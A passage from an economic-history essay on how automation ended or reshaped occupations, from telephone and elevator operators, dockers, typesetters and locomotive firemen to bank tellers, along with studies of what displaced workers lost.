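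The number of women affected was also small relative to the workforce. Operators held about 2 per cent of women's jobs, which Feigenbaum and Gross compare with the shares of all American workers in 2017 who were cashiers (2.3 per cent), general office clerks (1.9 per cent) or customer service representatives (1.7 per cent). Their study is a reasonable guide to what might happen if machines took over one of those jobs in one place. Together, the three jobs employed nearly 6 per cent of workers, and a machine that could do all three would probably also do much of the work that displaced people would look for next.

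Office and restaurant work was growing in the 1920s and 1930s, and an automatic switch could not take dictation, type a letter or carry a plate. About 20 per cent of American women working outside farming held white-collar jobs in 1900, and by 1950 nearly half did. The telephone company wanted women with clear handwriting and a pleasant manner, which was much of what offices wanted too. But employers shut Black women out of many of these jobs, so the operators' case provides little evidence of how workers with fewer choices would have managed.

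Marriage also hides some of the loss. Only 41 per cent of the women the economists followed, including the matched neighbours, were still working ten years later. An operator of 19 who lost her job and married at 23 may have left paid work only slightly earlier than she had planned. Most men and women today expect to work for decades, which puts them closer to the operators over 25, who were the most likely to leave paid work because of dial telephones.

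Feigenbaum and Gross expect most jobs at risk from automation today to disappear more gradually than operators' jobs did, which would give young people time to choose other training. This forecast needs some qualification because it depends on how quickly employers adopt machines. The main reason to expect gradual adoption, which comes from their own study of AT&T, is that employers must often reorganise a business before a machine is useful. In 2023 they pointed out that AI had spread quickly in narrow uses such as detecting fraud and more slowly in complicated ones such as health care.

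AT&T had to replace telephones, directories, numbers and sometimes whole buildings before it could use the mechanical switch. Software that works with an employer's existing computers and files requires far fewer such changes, though someone still has to check its work and decide who is responsible for mistakes. AT&T's long delay is therefore better evidence about technologies that require new equipment around them than about those that work with what is already there.

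## 1945–1985: elevator operators, dockers, typesetters and locomotive firemen

American telephone operators had little say in how their jobs ended, partly because company unions had replaced independent ones in the early 1920s. After the Second World War, machines took over work in four other American occupations, whose workers had strong unions. The terms those unions won ranged from a few weeks' pay to a job for life.

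The table gives national counts from the U.S. Census Bureau, in thousands.

| Occupation | 1920 | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator operators | 41 | 97 | 77 | 37 |
| Dockers | 86 | 73 | 61 | 47 |
| Typesetters | 140 | 182 | 183 | 163 |
| Locomotive firemen | 91 | 57 | 39 | 14 |

*False Alarmism* (Atkinson and Wu, 2017) gives a higher figure for 1950 of 114,473 elevator operators. The difference from the published 97,000 is probably because the paper uses census files compiled at the University of Minnesota, which are a sample for that year. By either count, the number of elevator operators peaked in 1950.

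### Elevators without operators

Passengers could have run some elevators themselves long before 1950. The Boston engineer John H. Clark applied for a patent on push-button control in 1886, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. By the early 1900s, private houses and small apartment buildings had elevators without operators. Office towers were harder to automate because many people called several cars at once. In 1925, engineers at the elevator manufacturer Otis finished one of the first automatic systems for directing such traffic. The engineer Stephen Nichols, quoted in The Health Care Blog, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator to 1950, though he must mean the first in a large building. Meanwhile, the number of operators had more than doubled in thirty years.

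Elevator operators could bring a business district to a halt. On 24 September 1945, some 11,000 operators and maintenance workers in 975 Manhattan office buildings walked out at the morning rush hour, according to the wire report *Liftmen Strike*. Thousands of office workers climbed the stairs, some of them in the 102-storey Empire State Building. *Lift Workers’ Strike* (Timaru Herald, 1945) reported that on the fifth day the War Labor Board persuaded both sides to accept arbitration.

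In a thesis on this strike and a dock strike that autumn, Parziale (2021) argues that the strikers' strength came largely from other workers, who refused to cross picket lines or stopped work in sympathy. Employers saw this as a threat and secured the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted sympathy strikes. The elevator strike also gave landlords a reason to want elevators without operators. But there were more operators in 1950 than in 1940, so if the strike hastened automation, the effect took some years to appear.

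Landlords also had to persuade people to ride without an operator. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015) compares the public's distrust to later unease about driverless cars. According to Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, many passengers in the 1950s struggled to work the elevator themselves, and Westinghouse and Otis developed recorded messages to guide them. Some riders were still afraid in 1963. A news report from that November, reproduced by Realtime 1960s as *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), describes young women who would not enter an empty elevator and waited until perhaps half a dozen people were inside.

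By then, the number of operators in New York had fallen from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000, their union president, Thomas Shortman, said in the same report. If careers lasted forty years and nobody joined, about 11,000 operators would have retired by 1963. The other 14,000 would have left before retirement, because landlords dismissed them or they found something else. The Empire State Building was about to dismiss 65 of its 100 operators. It planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators, and its managers expected to recover the money within five years.

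Building rules gave operators some protection, though they mainly protected tenants. Operators in good apartment houses also watched the lobby, announced guests, sorted mail and carried parcels, which a push-button elevator could not do. In *Katz 737 Corp. v. Weaver* (1957), a Park Avenue landlord challenged the rent administrator's decision that he could automate two elevators only if he kept a second attendant in the lobby. The New York Supreme Court judge upheld the condition because a single doorman could not guard the building and do the operators' other work as well. The judge's reasons all concerned the tenants' safety and convenience, but the condition preserved a job that a former operator could have filled.

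The operators' union contract offered little. 32BJ SEIU's *2020 Commercial Building Agreement* (2020) still has a clause for workers who lose their jobs when a New York landlord converts to automatic elevators. Workers with 25 years' service get 11 weeks' pay, compared with 10 after other layoffs, and those with five years get two weeks' pay instead of one. A committee may also give long-serving workers preference for vacancies if they lose their jobs shortly before they qualify for a pension. Another clause, on pay cuts before February 1966, suggests that some of these terms date from the 1960s, though they may have been different then.

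Nobody seems to have traced elevator operators from one census to the next, as Feigenbaum and Gross did with telephone operators. Some probably became doormen or porters in the same buildings. A few kept the old job for decades. In 1991 a city official told the Los Angeles Times (*When You Need a Lift*) that "you can almost count on one hand" the hand-operated elevators left in Los Angeles, where the city inspected about 18,000 elevators and dumbwaiters.

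### What employers paid for on the West Coast docks

Contracts and customs on the Pacific coast limited how much cargo a sling could lift and set a minimum number of dockers to work a ship. Dockers could also insist on handling cargo again when it reached the pier ready for loading. These rules kept men in work and slowed the ships, so the dockers could bargain for something in return for giving them up.

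In October 1960 the dockers' union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, agreed to give up most of the work rules in a deal with the Pacific Maritime Association, which bargained for the shipping and stevedoring companies. The *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers use labour-saving machines and no longer required them to hire "unnecessary men". It still set a minimum gang of eight or nine, including four men in the ship's hold, plus two to four more when men moved the cargo by hand. If the sides disagreed about how many men a new method needed, the employers' number applied until an arbitrator ruled, and the men had to keep working in the meantime.

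In return the employers paid for a $29 million fund, made up of $1.5 million that had already built up and $5 million a year for five and a half years. Part of the money guaranteed dockers a minimum number of paid hours a week if new methods reduced their work, but not if hours fell because trade was slack. The rest paid for other benefits, including early retirement, which the two sides could jointly make compulsory. If the money ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion. If the union broke the agreement by stopping work, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, roughly one day's share of their yearly payment.

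Only "present fully registered longshoremen and Clerks, minus attrition" could benefit. This excluded anyone who joined later, as well as casual workers and partially registered men, who would be the first to lose work when gangs got smaller. As registered men retired or died, fewer people had a claim on the employers.

The agreement came just before containers spread. These steel boxes are packed away from the ship and lifted aboard whole by crane, so nobody has to stow their contents in the hold. The number of US dockers fell from 61,000 in 1960 to 47,000 in 1970, but this count covers every coast, and part of the fall happened before containers were common. By 1971 the West Coast union wanted a guaranteed full week's work or pay, more control over work on containers, and an allowance for men who wanted to leave ports with little work. Talks made little progress on the guarantee or the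 containers, and its members struck that July.

Dock work survived with smaller crews of crane drivers, vehicle drivers and lashers, but the gangs who carried and stowed loose cargo by hand disappeared. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights* puts average pay for full-time registered longshore workers at $225,000 in 2024. The association represents employers, who have an interest in showing how well they pay, but even a much lower figure would be unusually high for manual work.

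### Lifetime jobs for New York's typesetters

For most of the twentieth century, newspaper typesetters worked at a Linotype, a machine with a keyboard that cast each line of text in hot metal. Photocomposition, which computers could control, put the text on photographic paper instead and needed far fewer people. In New York the typesetters belonged to Typographical Union No. 6, known as Big Six, which was strong enough to keep publishers paying for "bogus", copy that typesetters set and the newspaper then threw away.

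Big Six, the New York typesetters' union, fought with the publishers over the new machines for more than a decade. After a 114-day newspaper strike in 1962–63, the publishers gave up their right to introduce new automation in a 1965 deal, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*. Dorothy Schiff, publisher of the New York Post, tried to install a typesetting computer anyway, and the union demanded half the savings in wages. Schiff refused to pay while the paper's finances were shaky and removed the computer, according to TIME's *Newsmen v. Printers*. The reporters' union was alarmed because its members would also lose their jobs if more papers closed.

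By 1974 the typesetters' union had lost much of its power to stop newspapers from printing. Its president, Bertram Powers, had seen the danger the previous autumn, when he went to a trade show disguised as an apprentice and asked a salesman about a photocomposing machine. When his members struck the Daily News in May 1974, the paper kept printing two million copies a day without them, according to an account that History of Information reproduces.

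Yet two months later Big Six won the best terms of any union described here. Under an agreement of 29 July 1974, the New York Times, the Daily News and other papers could automate typesetting in return for effectively guaranteeing the jobs of 1,785 printers and regular substitutes, 810 of them at the Times. The contract ran for eleven years. TIME's *New York Goes Modern* reported that members approved it by 1,009 votes to 41, using white and black marbles.

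The union got a surprising amount, given that it had just failed to stop one newspaper. One reason may be that the publishers still needed its consent because of concessions they had made in 1965. Another is that the Times was less ready than the Daily News. It printed its last Linotype issue on 2 July 1978, four years after the agreement, and a hostile workforce could have made those years very expensive.

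Employers can also buy back lifetime guarantees. Detroit's newspapers had given similar guarantees. After a long strike, which the unions called off in 1997, a new contract offered $70,000 each for early retirement to about 90 of the workers who still had them, according to the communications workers' union CWA.

London's printers got much less out of a similar fight. In January 1986 more than 5,000 print workers at Rupert Murdoch's British newspapers, including The Times and The Sun, went on strike over the terms for moving to a new plant at Wapping, in east London. The company dismissed them and printed the papers at Wapping, where it had secretly equipped the plant and recruited members of the electricians' union to run it. Lorries carried the papers past the pickets, so railway workers could not help the strikers by refusing to move them. Recent laws had also restricted picketing and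 sympathy strikes, and a court seized the funds of one of the print unions. The strike collapsed in February 1987, and the printers got severance pay but not their jobs.

### Firemen on engines without a fire

A fireman on a steam locomotive tended the fire to keep up the steam pressure. Diesel locomotives had no fire to tend, but union agreements kept a fireman in the cab, where he could watch the track and help the engineer, who drove the train. Railway managers called this "featherbedding", their word for paying people to do unnecessary work. The unions said trains were safer with a second man.

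In 1960 the railways and the unions agreed to put the question to a presidential commission with five members from each side and five neutral members. After 13 months, it reported in February 1962 that firemen were unnecessary except on passenger trains. The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963) explains that the commission proposed abolishing most of the jobs by not replacing men who left, and paying benefits to the junior firemen it expected to lose their jobs. On safety, it found a fireman necessary only in rare situations. But according to the D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R* (1969), the commission said that a yard engine should not run without a fireman until it had a working dead-man control, which stops the engine if the driver lets go.

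The railways reluctantly accepted the report, but the unions did not. With a national rail strike approaching, Congress passed a law on 28 August 1963 that sent the dispute to binding arbitration, according to the National Mediation Board's *1964 Annual Report* (1964). Congress had never before forced arbitration to prevent a national rail strike. On 26 November the arbitrators ruled that almost all of the 33,000 firemen on diesel freight and yard trains were "not necessary", as quoted in TIME, and that the railways should phase them out.

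The number of firemen fell from 39,000 in 1960 to 14,000 in 1970, a drop of 64 per cent. If nobody had joined and men had left only through retirement after forty-year careers, the drop would have been about 25 per cent. Many of the other men who left became engineers, the usual promotion for a fireman, while others lost their jobs or quit. The census counts do not distinguish these groups, so "attrition" may have been harder on junior men than the word suggests.

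Railway telegraphers, whose work was also shrinking, had briefly done better. Their union obtained a virtual guarantee from the Southern Pacific that it would keep its telegraphers until they died or retired, then demanded a veto over job cuts on 33 other railways. In 1962 an arbitrator ruled against the veto, and TIME's *An End to Featherbedding* predicted that this ruling, rather than the Southern Pacific guarantee, would set the pattern.

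### Why some unions got better terms

Whether an employer could afford to guarantee jobs depended on what the machine saved besides wages. Automatic elevators in the Empire State Building were worth buying because they would take 65 operators off the payroll. If the building's managers expected to recover $2 million in five years, they were counting on saving about $400,000 a year. If they had instead promised all 65 operators a job until retirement, and the operators' ages were evenly spread over a forty-year career, the saving would have started at nothing and grown by about $10,000 a year. The elevators would then have taken twenty years to pay for themselves. Eleven weeks' severance pay would have delayed payback by only eleven weeks, which a landlord could easily afford, but a job guarantee would have removed most of the reason to automate.

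The docks were different because a ship earns nothing while it sits in port. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* notes that employers wanted to end practices that slowed "the free flow of cargo or ship turnaround". Faster loading would make them money even if they kept every registered docker on the payroll, so they could pay the dockers and still gain. The New York Post had much smaller savings to share, so when the union demanded half of them, the paper did not get its computer and the union received no payment.

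Large savings from new technology were not enough to win workers a settlement if the employer could make those savings without their consent. Murdoch stood to save a great deal at Wapping, but he had a working plant and a replacement workforce before the strike began. Landlords could switch to automatic elevators one building at a time, and each conversion left fewer operators to strike. Dockers and New York typesetters had written rules that employers wanted to remove, and they gave up those rules in exchange for concessions while they could still stop or slow the work.

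Having too much power to stop work could also hurt a union. A strike in nearly a thousand office buildings was a nuisance that a mayor could try to settle, but a national rail strike would have cut off food and fuel, so Congress stepped in and the firemen lost the right to refuse. The National Mediation Board's *PEB 164 Report* put them at only about 4 per cent of employees on the large railways, which meant that few other people had a direct stake in their jobs.

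Whether employers bargained through a single body probably mattered less. It helped on the docks, where companies along the whole coast paid into one fund and none could undercut the others by refusing to pay. But New York's landlords also bargain through one association, and the elevator operators' terms were still poor. The railways bargained as a group, which made a national strike possible and led Congress to impose arbitration.

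None of these unions obtained anything for entrants. The dockers' fund was for men already registered, and the printers' guarantee covered 1,785 existing workers. Attrition protects incumbents because the employer saves money by not hiring their successors. Everyone who voted on the New York contract was an incumbent, and 96 per cent approved it. A school-leaver who might have learned typesetting in 1975 had no vote and no claim to compensation, even though the agreement had closed the trade to newcomers.

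## 1950–2026: counting vanished occupations, and the case of bank tellers

James Bessen found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. Automatic controls replaced elevator operators after the Second World War. Bessen's finding is widely quoted, and in Time's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away*, he offers this history as a reason for optimism about AI.

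Bessen was replying to a 2013 forecast by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers, that 47 per cent of American jobs were potentially automatable within perhaps a decade or two. They had started by judging, with a group of machine-learning researchers, which of 70 occupations machines could already do in full, and picked 37, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. Bessen pointed out that three years later machines had not fully taken over any of the 37. He then looked back over sixty years to see how often machines had fully taken over an occupation.

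### How Bessen got to one

The Census Bureau revises its list of occupations, so the 1950 and 2010 lists can't be compared directly. Bessen used a conversion by IPUMS, a data project at the University of Minnesota that recodes jobs from different censuses into a common scheme. He checked every 1950 occupation that had been renamed or merged into a broader group, then assigned a cause to each real disappearance.

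That last step requires judgement, and Bessen reports it in a short paragraph, as background to a study of computers. He gives one example of each cause: boardinghouse keepers for falling demand, telegraph operators for obsolete technology, and elevator operators for automation.

Press coverage gives more figures. According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, 32 of 270 occupations ended because demand fell and five because they became technologically obsolete. Fox republished the article from the news site Newser, where Harthorne (2017), in *Number of US Occupations Automated Since 1950*, credited the business site Quartz. Newser and Quartz both call Bessen a Harvard economist, though he was at Boston University, which suggests that Newser took its other details from Quartz too.

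Bessen himself gives the figure of 270 in his column *Why automation doesn't mean a robot is going to take your job* (2016), although his working paper has 271, and other researchers count 269 in the same list. The 32 and the five are harder to trace, because the column has only a note with the same two examples. That breakdown probably comes from a chart in Quartz's *Since the 1950s, just one profession out of 270 has disappeared*, under the heading "What happened to the occupations listed in the 1950 US Census?" Bessen may well have supplied the numbers, but without a list of the 32 occupations nobody can check how he classified them.

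If the split is right, 38 of the 270 occupations (14 per cent) disappeared in sixty years. Technology ended six of them, but the famous count leaves out five of those six because of how Bessen defines automation.

### Counting under other rules

Bessen leaves out telegraph operators because he wanted to know whether machines reduce the total amount of work, and a new product that replaces an old one usually needs workers of its own. Carriage makers lost their trade to the car, but car factories hired body makers. He leaves out self-service, such as the airline kiosk, for a similar reason. These rules suit a study of total employment better than a count of how often technology ends people's occupations. A strict reading of the self-service rule would even make elevator operators a mixed case, because the passenger now presses the button.

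Locomotive firemen are a good test of Bessen's claim that elevator operators were the only occupation lost to automation. According to U.S. Census Bureau counts, the number of firemen fell by 75 per cent between 1950 and 1970, while the number of elevator operators fell by 62 per cent. Bessen must have treated firemen either as surviving in some category or as disappearing for another reason, perhaps because steam engines went out of use. But railway customers still wanted their freight moved, so the firemen's case looks much more like automation than like the fall in demand that ended the boardinghouse.

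Typesetters don't count as a vanished occupation either, but for a different reason. Before the 1980s, a designer drew a page, sent it to typesetters to produce, then marked corrections and sent it back for them to redo. Desktop publishing software let designers make the changes themselves, so publishers hired more designers and fewer typesetters. Bessen describes this as one occupation using machines to replace another. Some typesetters lost their jobs, but the count treats the occupation as having shrunk, not disappeared.

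An occupation can lose most of its jobs and still survive. American broad-fabric mills, for example, lost about 95 per cent of their production workers between 1958 and 2011. That figure is for an industry, not an occupation, but cases like this would count as disappearances if the threshold were the loss of nine jobs in ten instead of every job.

Bessen's count also uses broad categories, so it would miss any specialist job that disappeared inside a larger occupation. Even the Victorian census, which had far more categories, did not show the changes within bootmaking. Because the count starts in 1950, it leaves out hand spinners and handloom weavers, the two largest groups of workers in Britain to lose their trades to machines.

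Adding telegraph operators, firemen and typesetters would raise the count from one to only four out of 271. Even under these looser rules, the count supports Bessen's main claim that between 1950 and 2010 machines seldom took over the whole of an occupation large enough for the census to list. It is much weaker evidence of how many people lost their occupation to technology, because it counts occupations rather than workers.

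Bessen also estimated how computers affected employment from 1980 to 2013, using the share of workers in an occupation who used computers as a rough measure of automation. At the average level of computer use, an occupation's employment grew 1.7 per cent a year faster. But occupations grew more slowly when other people in the same industry used computers, which offset most of the gain, leaving 0.45 per cent a year. In a November 2015 version the figures were 0.9 per cent and −0.07 per cent, so the total effect was close to zero in both versions but differed in direction. Bessen warns that the association may not be causal. In both versions, he finds that much work moved from people without computers to people with them, mostly from low-paid occupations to better-paid ones.

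### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

The transformation argument depends on new occupations appearing as well as old ones surviving. The usual evidence is that most Americans now do work that did not exist in 1940, a finding from *New Frontiers* (2024), by the economist David Autor and three co-authors.

The Census Bureau keeps an index of tens of thousands of job titles, which its clerks use to classify the occupations people write on census forms. The bureau adds titles as new kinds of work appear. Autor and his co-authors compared successive editions from 1940 to 2018 and identified the new titles, such as wind turbine technician and sommelier. They estimate that about 60 per cent of workers in 2018 had jobs with titles added since 1940. They had to estimate this share because published census data give the number of people in each occupation but not the number with each title.

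The 60 per cent figure for new work and the finding that only one occupation was automated away use different units. Autor and his co-authors count new work by job title, of which there are tens of thousands, while Bessen counts lost work by occupation, of which there are 271. A sommelier is new by the first measure but would count as another restaurant server by the second. Quoting the two figures together therefore understates losses relative to gains, which makes the transformation argument look stronger than it is. A fair comparison would also count the titles that fell out of use. Hillary Vipond counted gains and losses in the same detail in her study of English bootmaking and found that the losses slightly exceeded the gains.

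The study also compares the text of patents with job descriptions to distinguish two kinds of invention. Automating inventions resemble the tasks workers already do, and so are likely to replace them. Augmenting inventions resemble what an occupation produces, and so are likely to make its workers more useful or give them new things to do. New job titles appeared more often in occupations exposed to augmenting inventions, while demand for labour fell in those exposed to automating ones. Since 1980, the losses from automation have grown, but the gains from augmentation have not. New work was mostly in middle-paid factory and office jobs from 1940 to 1980, and since then has been mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services.

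By another measure, new work still matters a great deal. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that about half of employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose titles or tasks changed, according to Quartz (2026). The two results are compatible because new work can account for much of job growth and still not make up for what automation removes. Neither measures whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones.

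### Why cash machines did not end the bank teller

Bank tellers became the standard example of an occupation that changed and survived. According to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), a Chemical Bank branch on Long Island installed the first American cash machine in 1969, and there were about 100,000 by 1990. Many people expected the machines to automate tellers' work, as the name "automated teller machine" suggested. In 2011 President Obama still cited them as an example of businesses learning to manage with fewer workers.

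Banks had a strong reason to install cash machines. A transaction cost 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a teller, according to *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026) by David Oks, who writes a newsletter on economics and technology. Oks also notes that the law did not treat a cash machine as a branch, so banks could put machines where interstate banking rules kept them from opening branches.

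Autor, whom Oks quotes, explains why tellers kept their jobs. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers per branch fell by more than a third, but the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 per cent because branches that needed fewer tellers were cheaper to run. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling credit cards and loans. Teller employment held up, and Bessen found that it grew by 2 per cent a year after 2000.

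This fits a model by Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in which workers who lose a narrow set of tasks to a machine spend more time on their remaining tasks, which reduces job losses or even reverses them.

Autor's two figures do not quite produce the rise in teller jobs that people often cite them for. If tellers per branch fall by a third, branches have to rise by half to keep total employment level. With 40 per cent more branches, there would be 7 per cent fewer tellers. Autor gives both figures as "more than", and they leave out rural branches, so the national total could still have risen. But the arithmetic suggests that the new branches roughly replaced the lost jobs and added few beyond that.

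It is also unclear how many of the new branches were due to cash machines. Autor says that deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches. States had long restricted where banks could open them, and in 1994, in the middle of the period, Congress lifted most of the federal limits on branching across state lines. If banks would have opened all the new branches anyway, the number of tellers would have risen by 40 per cent without cash machines. In that case the machines eliminated about a third of the jobs that would otherwise have existed, and deregulation hid the loss. If banks opened the new branches only because cash machines made branches cheaper to run, the machines eliminated almost no jobs. The true effect is probably somewhere in between, but it can't be worked out from the national totals alone.

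Bessen gave other examples of the same pattern. Barcode scanners cut cashiers' checkout times by 18 to 19 per cent, yet the number of cashiers rose by 2.1 per cent a year from 1980 to 2013. The number of paralegals also grew after software began searching legal documents for them. He suggested that the cash machine might be "more a representative example than an exception".

### After 2010

By the time economists were telling this story, it was going out of date. The United States had 332,000 full-time bank tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022, according to Oks. Cash machines are an unlikely cause of the decline, because by 2010 they had existed for forty years and were already everywhere they were likely to be installed. The financial crisis is unlikely too, because there were about as many tellers in 2010 as in 2007 and the decline continued after the banks recovered.

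Oks blames the smartphone. Cash machines took over some of the work done in branches, but customers still visited, so it was worth having someone there to serve them and sell to them. Apps let customers check a balance, pay a bill or deposit a cheque by photographing it without going to a branch, and as the visits stopped, banks closed branches. The number of branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30 per cent, mostly in wealthier areas, where people took up digital banking first. Bank of America closed about 40 per cent of its branches between 2008 and 2025. Oks concludes that machines seldom displace people by doing tasks within an existing way of working, and that the danger comes when a new way of working makes the tasks unnecessary.

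"The iPhone" is shorthand for several changes. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* notes that paying in a cheque by phone also required a change in the law, which Congress made in 2003. One reader of Oks's post asked why home computers had not had the same effect, since polls showed widespread online banking by 2005. This may be because people could see their accounts and pay bills on a home computer but still had to go to a branch to pay in a cheque.

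Oks's figures also show that branch closures cannot be the whole explanation. The American population grew by about 8 per cent between 2010 and 2022, so a 30 per cent fall in branches per person means roughly a quarter fewer branches. The number of full-time tellers fell by half, so the average branch must have had about a third fewer of them. Fewer visits would explain that too, so it is consistent with mobile banking as a cause. But some of the fall may reflect a change of job title, since banks have been combining the jobs of teller and salesperson under titles such as "universal banker". These workers may still take deposits at a counter, but surveys may not count them as tellers.

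The number of full-time tellers fell by about 5.7 per cent a year from 2010 to 2022. Retirement alone would have produced less than half that rate if tellers stayed in the job for forty years. Many probably leave much sooner, since the job takes only about a month to learn. Banks may therefore have been able to cut a large share of these jobs by not replacing people who left, as AT&T did with its young operators.

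How far teller employment has fallen depends on whether part-time tellers are counted. J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, told the New York Times that there were more tellers than when the cash machine was invented. Oks, who counts only full-time tellers, replied that there are far fewer. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, a page from the University of Michigan's Ford School, gives just under 300,000 tellers in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010, which evidently includes part-time workers. If the 600,000 fell in the same proportion as Oks's count, there were about 300,000 tellers in 2022, about as many as in 1970. The Ford School also reports a 15 per cent drop between 2022 and 2023, which would put the total clearly below the 1970 level. Vance is therefore probably wrong, though by less than Oks's numbers imply.

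### Mergers, deregulation and interest rates

The timing of mobile banking fits the fall, but bank mergers also closed branches. When two banks merge, they often have branches on the same street and close one of them. Bank of America bought the Chicago bank LaSalle in 2007, so some of the branches it later closed were probably duplicates. Oks also cites the fall in Bank of America's workforce from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018, but this is weak evidence about tellers. The bank had taken on a large mortgage business when it bought Countrywide in 2008, and it needed fewer and fewer people to deal with the bad loans.

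Mergers do not explain the national pattern, however, because American banks also merged throughout the 1990s and early 2000s, while the number of branches rose. A merger gives a bank two branches where one might do, but whether one is enough depends on how many customers still come in. Mergers probably determined which branches closed first, but mobile banking better explains why so many could close without banks losing their customers.

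Deregulation may have contributed over a longer period. If banks rushed to open branches once the law allowed it, they may have opened too many, and some of the closures after 2009 would have come anyway. Part of the teller's earlier success would then have been temporary. Low interest rates may also have contributed, because banks earned very little on deposits after 2008, and collecting deposits is much of what a branch is for. But rates rose sharply in 2022, and the Ford School's figure suggests that the number of tellers kept falling. One year's figure can't settle whether low rates mattered, since banks take time to change their plans.

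The closures in wealthier areas are the best evidence for Oks's explanation, because neither mergers nor interest rates would obviously produce that pattern. A stronger test would compare similar towns where people took up mobile banking at different times, as Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities that got dial telephones at different times. Without such a test, it seems reasonable to treat mobile banking as the main cause of the closures, and mergers and interest rates as having affected when and where they happened.

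The teller example still supports part of what economists used it to argue. For about forty years, ATMs did much of the tellers' work without reducing the number of tellers, partly because lawmakers let banks expand. But the example no longer supports the broader conclusion that a job that has survived one machine will adapt to the next. Demand for branches protected tellers' jobs, and that demand lasted only while customers had no easier way to reach their money.

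Bessen's count of occupations lost to automation may not change even if bank tellers disappear. Under his rules, a customer who photographs a cheque to deposit it is doing the teller's work as self-service, and a branch that nobody visits is obsolete, like the telegraph office.

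## 1980–2022: what workers in shrinking occupations lost

The number of full-time American bank tellers halved between 2010 and 2022, but that figure does not show what happened to the people who were tellers in 2010. Tax and social security records now let economists follow the same people for decades and see who changed occupation, who took a pay cut and who stopped earning. Historians of spinning and weaving have to infer this from petitions and parish reports.

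One of the most thorough of these studies, *Individual consequences of occupational decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2023), followed 877,324 people in Sweden who were aged 25 to 36 and in work in 1985, and added up what each earned until 2013. People of that age had mostly settled on an occupation but would not reach retirement before the records ended.

### Comparing a typist with a secretary

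Suppose two 30-year-old women worked in the same Swedish county in 1985 with the same schooling and pay, one as a typist and the other as a secretary. Over the next three decades, the number of typists fell sharply while the number of secretaries grew. The difference between the two women's earnings after 1985 is an estimate of what the typist lost because her occupation shrank. One pair is weak evidence, since either woman might have fallen ill or married someone wealthy, but the effects of such events largely cancel out over hundreds of thousands of people.

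The economists make all these comparisons at once with an equation:

earnings 1986–2013 = β × *D* + γ × (personal characteristics) + δ × (characteristics of the occupation) + error.

*D* is 1 for people whose 1985 occupation later declined and 0 for everyone else, so β is the average gap between the two groups among people with similar personal characteristics (sex, age, schooling, county and earnings in 1985).

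The economists identified declining occupations by comparing two editions of the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, a US government guide to careers. They counted an occupation as declining if it lost more than 25 per cent of its American jobs between 1984 and 2016, because smaller falls might have come from errors in matching the two editions. Swedish figures were less suitable because from 1996 they distinguished only 172 occupations and often merged shrinking ones into larger groups. Occupations that declined in America generally did so in Sweden too. The declining occupations, which included typists, telephone operators and clothing seamstresses, employed 13 per cent of Swedish workers in 1985. The economists could link most of the declines to a technology, and workers in those occupations lost about as much as workers in the other declining occupations.

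The comparison would be misleading if less able people had tended to choose the occupations that later declined. The economists checked this using the tests of cognitive skill that young men took when they enlisted in the military. Men in declining occupations had scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than other men, but the difference almost disappeared among men with the same personal characteristics.

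### A small average loss

Edin and colleagues give two main sets of estimates. One compares people with similar personal characteristics, and the other compares people who also worked in similar occupations and industries.

| Effect of being in a declining occupation in 1985 | Similar people | Similar people in similar jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in the occupation by 2013, relative to stable ones | −33% | −20% |
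| Time in work, 1986–2013 | −6 months | −2 months |
| Earnings, 1986–2013 | −5% | −2% |
| Chance of being in the same occupation in 2013 | −11 points | −4.5 points |

The stricter comparison is less likely to mix the effect of decline with the effects of other differences between jobs. But similar occupations tend to shrink together, so it also leaves smaller differences in decline to study, as the first row shows. In both comparisons, people lost roughly 1 per cent of their earnings for every 10 per cent by which their occupation fell behind. Over the 28 years, the loss was between one and two years of their pay at the start of the period.

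Extra unemployment accounts for about a third of the lost working time, and state retraining for just under a tenth. The rest is unexplained in the records and may include private training, job searches without unemployment benefit, and time out of the labour force. People aged 37 to 48 in 1985 lost four to eight months of work, about half of it by retiring slightly earlier. Annual losses were largest in the recessions of the 1990s and the late 2000s.

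### Why the lowest-paid lost most

The third of workers who earned least within their occupation in 1985 lost 8 to 11 per cent of their later earnings and 1.2 to 1.4 years of work. In the comparison of similar people, the lost earnings came to about 665,000 kronor each, or two years of average Swedish pay in 2013. The best-paid third lost about 91,000 kronor, roughly three months' pay, and in the stricter comparison they lost nothing. The records do not show hours, so some of the lowest earners probably worked part-time, but the pattern remained when the economists adjusted pay for sex, age and county.

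A simple economic model predicts the opposite of what Edin and colleagues found. If typists could become cashiers without delay or expense, the best typists would lose most, because few of them would be equally outstanding as cashiers, and the worst would have little to lose. Edin and colleagues can match their results only by assuming that changing jobs takes time and that people who will be good at the new job find one sooner. Under these assumptions, a bad typist spends longer looking for work and then earns low pay in the new job.

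The lowest-paid and best-paid workers were both more likely to leave a declining occupation than those in the middle, though the result for the best-paid is less certain. According to the economists, the lowest-paid left when they lost their jobs, while the best-paid left by choice.

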